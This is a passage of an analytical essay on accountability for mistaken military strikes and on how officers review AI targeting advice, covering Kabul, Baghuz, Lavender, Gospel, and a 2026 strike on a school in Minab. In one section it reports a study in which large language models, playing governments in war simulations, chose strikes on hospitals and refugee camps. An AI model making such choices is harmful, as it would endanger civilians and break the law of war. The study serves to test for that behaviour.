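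*No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing*, from BuzzFeed News, reported that MSF called the punishments "out of proportion" to the destruction of a protected hospital. The head of Physicians for Human Rights thought the failures looked like gross negligence and called for criminal proceedings. Amnesty International wanted an independent investigation because it doubted the Pentagon's record of policing itself. General Joseph Votel, who announced the penalties, said they could keep people from being promoted or staying in the service, according to CBS News. A reprimand can do that, but six of the 16 people punished received only counselling.

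Margulies thinks prosecutors could also have considered charging the ground commander with making false statements to investigators, though he doubts it would have been worth the trouble. That charge best fitted the evidence. A homicide charge would have been hard to prove after so many separate errors.

### Baghuz, 2019

On 18 March 2019, Islamic State fighters making a last stand at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, who asked their American allies for air support. Hathaway and Khan report that the US ground force commander authorised the strikes after receiving incorrect confirmation that there were no civilians in the area.

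Chappell's *Towards Accountability* draws on the *New York Times* to recount an airstrike on a crowd of women and children. An American drone was filming the crowd when a fighter jet dropped a 500-pound bomb on them. Two 2,000-pound bombs then killed most of the survivors. One analyst asked on a secure chat system who had dropped the bomb, and another replied that it had hit 50 women and children.

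The military first estimated that the strike had killed about 70 people. An Air Force lawyer flagged it as a possible war crime, which should have led to an investigation, but none took place. The unit that ordered the strike assessed the civilian casualties itself, and coalition forces bulldozed the site.

The public learned of the strike from the *New York Times* in November 2021. Central Command then said that it had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not count another 60 dead as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. A Pentagon review in 2022 criticised the military's first examination of the strike but found no breach of the law or of the rules of engagement, and nobody was disciplined. A senior official blamed faulty intelligence from the Syrian partners. The Pentagon published only a two-page summary of the review.

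Chappell adds that the Pentagon counted every adult man killed as a combatant, armed or not, and did not explain why. If it judged these men only by sex and age, group prejudice distorted its count of civilian deaths.

### Kabul, 2021

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is unusual because the military's own investigator named a cognitive bias as one of its causes. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. CBS News' *No troops will be charged in Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that intelligence then indicated that someone in a white Toyota Corolla intended to attack the airport.

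US forces watched one such car for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Hathaway and Khan list several ordinary actions that the watchers interpreted as signs of a plot: someone loaded a package "gingerly", the car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone opened and shut a gate behind it. A US missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, including 22 who were directly involved. The Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a fact sheet on his findings, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched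 Kabul airstrike*. Said found no violation of law. He recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how staff check for civilians. His full report remained classified.

Said called the failure "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He left any discipline to the commanders. In mid-November, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Pentagon might change its policies to hold leaders accountable when strikes killed civilians, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Austin to Review Strike Policies After Civilian Deaths*.

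On 13 December the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, announced that Austin had accepted the recommendations of the two generals who had reviewed Said's report. The recommendations covered procedures, and neither general had recommended punishing anyone or expressly advised against it. Kirby said the strike had not resulted from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership, so he did not expect anyone to be held personally accountable.

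Amnesty International USA responded to Said's findings by saying that "mistakes were made" is not a sufficient answer (*U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike*, 2021). Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised Said for treating the strike as unique when his own account raised questions about how the whole drone programme worked. Human Rights Watch (2021) described the decision as part of a longer series of failures to respond to civilian harm. The military knew of civilian casualties by two o'clock on the morning after the strike but did not officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan* (2023).

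The fact sheet defends the people who carried out the strike on the grounds that they had less time than the investigators. This is a fair defence of their failure to see the child in the last two minutes, but it is less convincing for the eight hours before, when they had time to look for an innocent explanation. Watching for longer also gave them more ordinary behaviour that they could interpret as part of a plot.

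Commanders may have punished people over Kunduz but not over Kabul partly because the Kunduz investigators identified rules that people had broken. In Kabul, Said found that people had misinterpreted evidence but had not broken any rule. If commanders generally work this way, a biased soldier who follows procedure is unlikely to be punished, but three famous cases cannot establish such a pattern. Publicity may also matter. MSF could publicise the Kunduz strike within hours, while no comparable organisation spoke for the people killed at Baghuz.

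### World Central Kitchen and Hawija

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven aid workers in Gaza. Hathaway and Khan note that the Israeli military called the strike a grave mistake and attributed it to misidentification. The charity had told the military its route in advance.

The military published the results of its inquiry within days. Its officers had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks, assumed that gunmen had then moved to the cars, and mistaken a bag for a weapon. As in Kabul, each conclusion made the next easier to believe. The military dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three commanders above them, including the general in charge of its Southern Command. It also sent the findings to its chief lawyer, who decides on criminal cases. As of 2026, no prosecution seems to have followed.

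These penalties came faster than those for Kunduz and reached higher ranks, but this case may not be typical either, because most of the dead were foreigners whose governments demanded answers. Israel also admitted mistakes in other strikes around that time, including one that killed two people after someone marked a bicycle as a rocket launcher.

In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in an operation that the US military had planned. The planners expected no civilian deaths and thought the nearest civilian structure of concern was a shed. They did not know that displaced families were living around the industrial district. The explosives in the factory blew up, and as many as 70 civilians died. The Dutch defence minister worked to keep the investigation's findings secret, according to Hathaway and Khan, and the cover-up led to a special hearing in parliament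 once the public learned of it.

The American records on Hawija help explain why it can be hard to find someone to punish. The Air Force's chief of targets said that staff had spent hours reworking the plan to get the estimate of civilian harm low enough for approval, and that this was standard practice. Hathaway and Khan point out that the specialist who made the estimate can blame the commander for demanding a low figure, while the commander can say the strike was within the limits and relied on the specialist's estimate.

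### What 1,300 assessments contain

Famous strikes are a poor guide to ordinary ones, for which the best evidence comes from the US air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military assessed each allegation of civilian casualties and labelled it "credible" if it thought the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Khan requested 1,390 of these assessments and sued the Pentagon to get them. She received more than 200 for allegations labelled credible and about 1,100 for those labelled "non-credible".

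Hathaway, Khan and their assistants read the credible assessments, looked for cases in which a mistake had apparently caused a death, and compared some of them with public sources. They also drew on Khan's reporting for the *New York Times*, which compared the military's conclusions with evidence from the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. The table gives their figures. The shares do not add up to 100 per cent because a single strike can involve several factors.

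| Factor | In the military's own records | At sites the *New York Times* visited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4% of credible cases | 17% of incidents |
| Failing to detect civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases; nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Further explosions set off by the strike | Nearly a third of acknowledged casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
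| Someone entering the area after the weapon's release | More than half of credible cases; 10% of acknowledged casualties | No figure |
| Doubtful judgement of proportionality | At least a quarter of casualties | No figure |

The error the military recognised most often was a person walking into view when the bomb was already falling, which is also the kind for which it is hardest to blame anyone. It recorded far fewer misidentifications than the reporters found. Part of the difference may arise because aerial video shows a passer-by much better than it shows whether a dead man was a fighter. But the reporters did not choose their sites at random, so their figure of 17 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the whole war. The military's records mention dead or injured children in 27 per cent of credible incidents, compared with 62 per cent in the reporters' sample.

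Some assessments show confirmation bias step by step. Near Raqqa, a special operations force looking for an explosives factory saw white bags in a walled compound, took them for ammonium nitrate, and attacked a truck leaving the compound. The blast reflected off a nearby building and looked like a second explosion. This seemed to confirm that the truck was carrying explosives, so the force got approval to strike three buildings. Analysts later found no ammonium nitrate and concluded that the site was probably a cotton gin. They conceded two civilian deaths but recommended no full investigation, saying it would teach them nothing new.

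In Mosul in 2015, planners decided that a villa was an Islamic State coordination centre partly because men outside opened and closed a gate for cars. Nobody saw weapons, but according to the assessment, the group tended to hide them. The strike hit two homes and killed four civilians.

Another case is closer to recklessness. In March 2016, planners considering a strike on a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul saw ten children playing nearby. They assumed the children were only passing through and would be gone at night. One participant in the meeting disagreed, because local customs about where children may play suggested that they lived there. The strike went ahead. The military accepted that ten children had died, while the *New York Times* counted 21 civilians killed, all from one family. In its assessment, the military still concluded that the coalition had fully complied with the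 law of war. The planners had heard a specific warning, as the reckless captain had, but unlike the captain they took a precaution by attacking at night. A prosecutor would have needed to find out whether anyone really believed this would protect the children.

In early 2017, planners preparing to bomb a house where they believed fighters slept saw three children on the roof. By the next day, they had added the children to their estimate of civilian harm and reclassified the house as a weapons factory, a target valuable enough to justify the higher estimate without a more senior officer's approval. The *New York Times* found that the strike had killed twelve civilians, and found no evidence of an Islamic State target at the site. Such a reclassification may have an innocent explanation, but an investigator should at least ask what new evidence prompted it.

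Just under 12 per cent of the credible incidents led to a full investigation, and only a quarter led to any further review, recommendation or lesson. The files record no disciplinary action. They mention one "potential" violation of the rules of engagement, over a failure to follow the procedure for identifying a target. Chappell reports fewer than a dozen condolence payments. Hathaway and Khan know of no US service member held criminally responsible for such a mistake in these campaigns.

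This evidence supports the claim that human soldiers already escape blame for honest mistakes, and shows that they usually escape milder penalties too. The military seldom investigated far enough to find out whether the mistakes were honest or reasonable, so some may not have been.

### How the investigations failed

Investigators relied mainly on video that crews had taken to see whether they had destroyed the target. The footage often lasted only seconds or minutes, too short to show rescuers pulling bodies from a collapsed building, and it missed people indoors, in cars or under market awnings. In more than 1,300 records, Hathaway and Khan found one visit to a strike site by military officials and one other case in which investigators interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses.

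The military often treated missing video as a reason to reject an allegation. After a report that a strike in al-Bab, Syria, had killed 12 civilians, the reviewing officer found three strikes in the area but no footage or chat logs, and closed the case. The press release said only that there was insufficient information. In another case, an officer was about to reject an allegation from Mosul but kept asking for the full video. When the officer eventually got it, it showed the blast reaching civilians.

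The strike logs were unreliable too, and one officer wrote in a file that nobody should use them to identify strikes. The coordinates for one strike in Mosul were more than eight kilometres off, on the wrong side of the city. Yet the military rejected at least 550 allegations, more than half of those it judged non-credible, because it could find no strike in the area. If bad logs caused even one in ten of these rejections, correcting those errors would add 55 credible cases, an increase of about a quarter.

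Investigators sometimes held witnesses to a stricter standard than their own side. An eyewitness to a 2015 attack on an electricity substation in Mosul correctly reported three strikes, but his account of the third bomb did not match the military's records. The officer reviewing the allegation thought it possible that civilians had died but rejected it because of discrepancies like this one. Khan later visited the site and established that at least 18 civilians had died, and the military changed its finding. In other cases, the military received new evidence but refused to reopen the file or took more than a year to do so.

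Many units also investigated their own strikes. One special operations unit dealt with an allegation near Raqqa in a single paragraph, saying it had found no evidence of civilian casualties. A closed unit can hide even murder. A four-year Australian inquiry found that 25 current or former members of the armed forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. Those killings were not mistaken strikes, but a closed unit could presumably hide a misread video too.

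Earlier investigations were often better. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) describes a review of more than 220 administrative investigations, most under the Army's standard procedure. One concerned Naiz Mohamed, whom US soldiers shot dead in Afghanistan in 2008 while he and his son were digging an irrigation ditch beside a road. The company commander thought they were planting a bomb and ordered warning shots. When neither man reacted, he took this as a reason to order lethal fire. The investigating officer interviewed members of Mohamed's family and community, and wrote a report of more than 92 pages in 40 days. A senior commander who reviewed it pointed out that an enemy would not normally ignore warning shots, and that the company commander could safely have moved soldiers closer to check.

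Even in that period, investigators interviewed civilians in only one case in five. In 2014 the military began using shorter assessments to handle the growing number of allegations. Mahanty accepts that this made staff less likely to ignore a report entirely, but thinks it made learning from mistakes harder. An officer filling one in has little reason to ask why a commander made a mistake, such as misreading two men with shovels.

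### Hidden penalties and unreported errors

Some soldiers may have received penalties that the public never heard about. The Pentagon withheld the names of the 16 people it disciplined over Kunduz, and a commander can counsel or retrain someone without announcing it. The records Khan obtained are also incomplete. She found missing or incomplete material in 68 of the 130 records in one court index, and Central Command could not locate many of the full investigations. An officer could also have received a reprimand months after an assessment closed, too late to appear in it.

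However, undisclosed penalties were probably uncommon. Assessments of credible cases usually covered whether anyone had recommended disciplinary action, so if penalties had been common, at least a few of the roughly 200 files should mention one.

Unreported errors are probably a bigger problem. Mahanty cites a 2013 survey that asked US personnel in Iraq whether they would turn in a comrade who had hurt or killed a civilian. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said yes. Investigators sometimes suspected that the first report of an incident had been falsified to hide possible harm. Crews may also believe that a mistaken strike was a success. In July 2016, US special operations forces reported killing 85 fighters at three "staging areas" near Tokhar, Syria, but they had hit houses, according to Khan's article in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. A former senior official told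 her that people in the military would almost never learn that they had misidentified a target, because nobody went to the site afterwards.

The record does not show what share of all strikes were mistaken, because it starts from allegations of harm rather than a sample of strikes. It also does not show how many people deserved punishment. Some of the officers behind these strikes may have acted as a reasonable commander would, and a fair system would not have punished them. But about 190 of the credible incidents were never fully investigated, so nobody established which of those involved carelessness.

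## Evidence on whether people who review AI advice use their own judgement

An investigator deciding whether an officer was careless to approve a mistaken recommendation needs to know how many careful officers would have caught the mistake. If 95 in 100 trained officers would have approved the same target, with the same screen and the same minute to decide, it is hard to call the approval careless, and the fault lies with whoever set up the review. If most would have noticed the error, the officer needs to explain the approval.

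Reviewers can accept bad advice out of automation bias or reject good advice out of algorithm aversion. Psychologists also distinguish errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a family car because the software labelled it a bomb, from errors of omission, such as failing to look for children in a house because the software did not report any.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait fired on a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the battery was not receiving the jet's identification signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the software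 had classified as a ballistic missile. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the jet, fired at the radar and hit a Patriot battery.

A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that friendly flights had outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. If the software had misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000, it would have raised about four false alarms for every enemy missile.

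The Vincennes crew misread accurate data, whereas the Patriot crews acted on a wrong classification. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did roughly what it was trained to do, so any inquiry into blame should begin with the people who designed the training. Describing the Patriot cases as automation bias, as people often do, attributes the cause to the operators' thinking instead.

### Experiments with the general public

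In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to it, and people who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Giving officers only a brief introduction to AI might therefore make them worse at reviewing its advice.

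Colin Holbrook and colleagues, also in 2024, found that people relied far too much on a robot's advice in simulated decisions to kill. Participants saw images of enemies and civilians too briefly to be certain which was which, and decided whether to fire. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were civilians who had no way to check the robot's advice, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to advice when uncertain than of how soldiers would respond.

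### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft under a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

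The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. In the hardest rounds, one of the three features was hidden.

| Behaviour | Trials counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | All easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (predicted rate) | Only easy trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
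| Did not switch when the AI was right | All easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The first two rows describe the same behaviour. The rates in the first row are lower because they include trials in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The AI was wrong about half the time, so leaving out the trials in which it was right roughly doubles the rates. The predicted rates also adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are more useful for deciding whom to blame, because an inquiry begins with a wrong recommendation. Cadets who received wrong advice about an easy aircraft followed it about one time in twelve.

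Even this figure is slightly too favourable to the cadets, because a cadet whose first answer was wrong had no right answer to abandon. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. If they did equally well on their first answers in the test, they abandoned about 11 per cent of their right answers when the advice was wrong. The same calculation for the public gives 35 per cent. But the public scored only 52 per cent in practice, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing can reasonably follow an adviser. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, though a score from five rounds is a rough measure of skill.

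Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as showing that participants rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of their responses, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The evidence for this is weak, because they appear to have counted every failure to switch as a rejection, even if the participant had agreed with the AI from the start. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' trials, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. In most of those cases, the cadet had probably already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

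Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. That might be true in a real unit, but in the experiment the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the result also shows how an unjustified assurance can mislead a careful person. If an army tells its officers that a system has passed its tests when it has not, the army should bear much of the blame for their trust in the system.

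The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but do not claim to have proved it. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The surveys also took place three years apart, the public sample came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

The cadets in the experiment identified aircraft from clear pictures, which is a different task from reviewing a file of intercepted calls as a tired officer. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a proposed target normally sees the software's recommendation first and may anchor on it.

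The experiment did not test errors of omission. These may matter more in practice, since US military records from Iraq and Syria list failure to detect civilians as a cause of civilian harm far more often than mistaking them for fighters.

### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which AI advice had no detectable effect. The 81 participants were trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each controlled a simulated remote gun and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger came near friendly soldiers. The trainees could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

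Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the right choice, although the trainees made mistakes that good advice might have prevented. In one set of clips the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, and the trainees chose correctly much less often when it was a camera. If the researchers used a standard logit model, their published figures imply that in the sharper videos trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and about 29 per cent with the camera. That would mean the trainees usually shot the person holding the camera, and that correct labels did little to stop them.

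The researchers' warning that the labels could be inaccurate may have led the trainees to ignore them altogether. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a change of around ten percentage points. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see, whereas an officer whose only evidence is a score based on phone records has nothing comparable to look at.

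### Serving personnel and proposed strikes

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied a task closer to the captain's job. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The difference was larger when the strike would cause heavy harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

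This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to computers. It is weaker evidence that they catch a computer's mistakes, because they could approve fewer strikes without rejecting the mistaken ones. If officers approved 60 per cent of the strikes that analysts proposed and 50 per cent of those that software proposed, they would trust the software less than the analysts but could still approve most of its errors. They might also be too trusting of the analysts, who mistook civilians for fighters in many of the strikes already described.

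The same caution applies to the effect of more detailed information. According to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), explanations reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. That is an improvement if the recommendations are sound, but a detailed and plausible explanation could also make someone accept a bad recommendation.

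One of Schneier's readers wondered whether the participants would have behaved differently if nobody had been studying them. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey, so participants presumably had no superior waiting for more targets. Another reader, summarising the results, noted that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that holds in combat, the decision to strike the people in the white saloon could depend partly on who is on duty.

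*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of more senior officers. In October 2023, students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55, rated their trust in AI systems in nine invented scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, when the system's use would cause the most civilian deaths.

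These officers clearly cared about error, but the survey measured what they said they would trust, not what they would do when given a recommendation. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. The system in the earlier example, which flagged 27,800 people, would easily meet that requirement, although more than a third of those people were civilians.

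### What people reported about Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a very different account of how Israeli personnel treated advice from Lavender, the AI system Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected militants. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) discusses their report. Lavender helped produce a list of 37,000 potential targets in the first weeks of the war, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute.

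The magazines relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, and then given sweeping approval to use its lists.

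At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking whether each target was male would have caught only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

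Later reporting contradicts part of this denial. An investigation published in the NZ Herald describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that estimates, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, which is the kind of prediction the military said it did not make. It also reports that several intelligence officers had long worried that faster decisions hid flaws in the technology, and that reports to senior leaders did not show how staff had obtained the intelligence. A leader who does not know that a name came from software cannot ask how often the software is wrong. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), David Kovar, a specialist in AI and cybersecurity who has Pentagon contracts, said Israel had not really used people to check whether the targets were legitimate.

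Kahn and colleagues doubt the 20-second figure. Nobody seems to have published records of how long officers spent on each target, though a targeting program could log that automatically.

The reports about Lavender and the experiment with Israeli personnel could both be accurate. The participants in *Black Box Warfare* judged strikes for themselves, whereas the officers in the magazines' account said the army had already approved the use of the lists. When staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following army procedures, Kahn and colleagues attribute this to a decision by senior officers, not to an operator's automation bias.

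Gospel, another Israeli system, proposes locations to attack. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, media reports suggest that a human analyst only confirms each target before a commander decides. The military says it aims for a "complete match" between the system's recommendations and those of a human analyst. This check could be a strong safeguard if the analyst starts from the raw intelligence and doesn't know what Gospel proposed, but if the analyst sees the proposal first, a match may show only that the analyst accepted it.

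### Bias in the recommendations themselves

How much a reviewer can catch also depends on the kind of error in the advice. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, looked for legal violations and regional bias in three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1). Newer models have since overtaken all three.

In each simulation, one model controlled six unnamed countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes on military targets, civilian targets, or dual-use targets such as railway stations and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, ten for each model in each of three regions: Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

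LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 67 per cent of its simulations, and averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. GPT-4o did so in about a third of its simulations, with an average of 1.50 strikes, and Gemini-2.5 in 17 per cent, with an average of 0.90. A simulation could include up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's average is little more than 1 per cent of the possible actions, but no lawful commander would order any of those strikes.

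The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but it did affect some choices of dual-use targets. Gemini-2.5 chose them 82 per cent more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56 per cent more often in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 chose them 48 per cent more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Most other regional differences were not significant, though with ten simulations per region, a small difference could easily go undetected.

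Drinkall also roughly estimated the death toll from striking each civilian and dual-use target, based on past attacks. The average estimated toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A commander who tested such a model only on the start of a conflict would underestimate the harm from strikes it might recommend later.

Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether military staff would have chosen better. The models played governments rather than advising an officer who could reject their advice.

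An officer would be unlikely to miss a proposal to bomb a refugee camp. Regional bias is much harder to catch, because each proposed strike on a railway station might look defensible by itself. Someone would see the bias only by comparing hundreds of proposals from different regions. It would be reasonable to blame a force that never made this comparison, though unfair to blame an individual reviewer for missing the bias.

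### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Armed forces can change what reviewers see, how much they have to do and how they train. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective screen designs make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

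One promising design would have the officer make a judgement before seeing the software's score, as in the cadets' experiment. The captain would first watch the video of the white saloon and record what it seemed to show. This would slow the captain down, and it would not work if the software had chosen which video to show, but it would leave a record of whether the captain had changed an answer to agree with the software.

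A screen can also show evidence against the recommendation, such as the minutes when the car was out of view. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that analysts and commanders must understand why a model produced a target and its level of certainty, and should confirm the target with other kinds of intelligence. Someone has to collect that intelligence, so a better screen cannot make up for a lack of staff.

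Workload may matter more than design. In a 1993 flight simulator study, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed most failures of an automated system when watching it was their only task, but missed many more when they also had to fly the aircraft and manage its fuel. An officer who must review AI advice while answering the radio, briefing a superior and following three other drones is in a similar position.

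Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI will handle technical details and leave people more time for questions such as legal compliance. That will happen only if commanders do not use the saved time to attack more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. A commander without extra staff must then leave some targets alone or check them less thoroughly.

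More accurate software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In a hypothetical example, one system is wrong in 10 per cent of its recommendations and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so two bad recommendations in every 100 get through. A better system is wrong in only 2 per cent, but reviewers trust it more and catch just 20 per cent of the errors, so 1.6 in every 100 get through. Mistaken approvals fall by only a fifth, even though the second system makes 80 per cent fewer errors.

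Training could counter this, but warnings alone work poorly. After hearing that the labels might be wrong, the Australian trainees seem to have ignored even the correct ones. Reviewers need practice in telling good recommendations from bad ones, with feedback after each decision.

An army could continue this practice in daily work by planting false recommendations among the real ones. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The software would have to cancel any planted target as soon as an officer approved it, and engineers would need to make very sure this worked. Headquarters could first do this safely in a separate exercise, though the exercise would be less realistic.

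Planting errors in the AI's advice would keep reviewers alert and show how many mistakes they catch under real conditions. An inquiry into a mistaken strike could then compare the reviewing officer with colleagues who had the same screen and workload. If they usually caught four in five planted errors of the same kind, the officer would have to explain missing this one. If they caught only one in ten, the commander who had seen that figure and continued the strikes would bear more responsibility.

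## Tracing fault after an AI-assisted strike: the Minab school

Nobody has published comparable catch rates for the US Central Command staff who prepared targets for the first day of the war with Iran. One of those targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US records still listed the school as a military site. On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, calls it the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

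### The dead, and how much is on record

The missiles struck during lessons. In July, six UN human rights experts wrote to Washington that the school had reportedly decided to close once the air strikes began, but parents could not get there in time. Their letter, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), says that the second missile reportedly killed survivors of the first who were sheltering.

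The two most detailed death tolls nearly agree. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's figure of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Other figures are higher. The UN experts wrote of at least 168 dead, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Someone has probably confused the total with the number of children, since both are given as 168. Iranian officials have also put the toll at more than 175, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

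Some of the evidence is public. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website. As for who fired, the United States is the only party to the war that has Tomahawks, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports.

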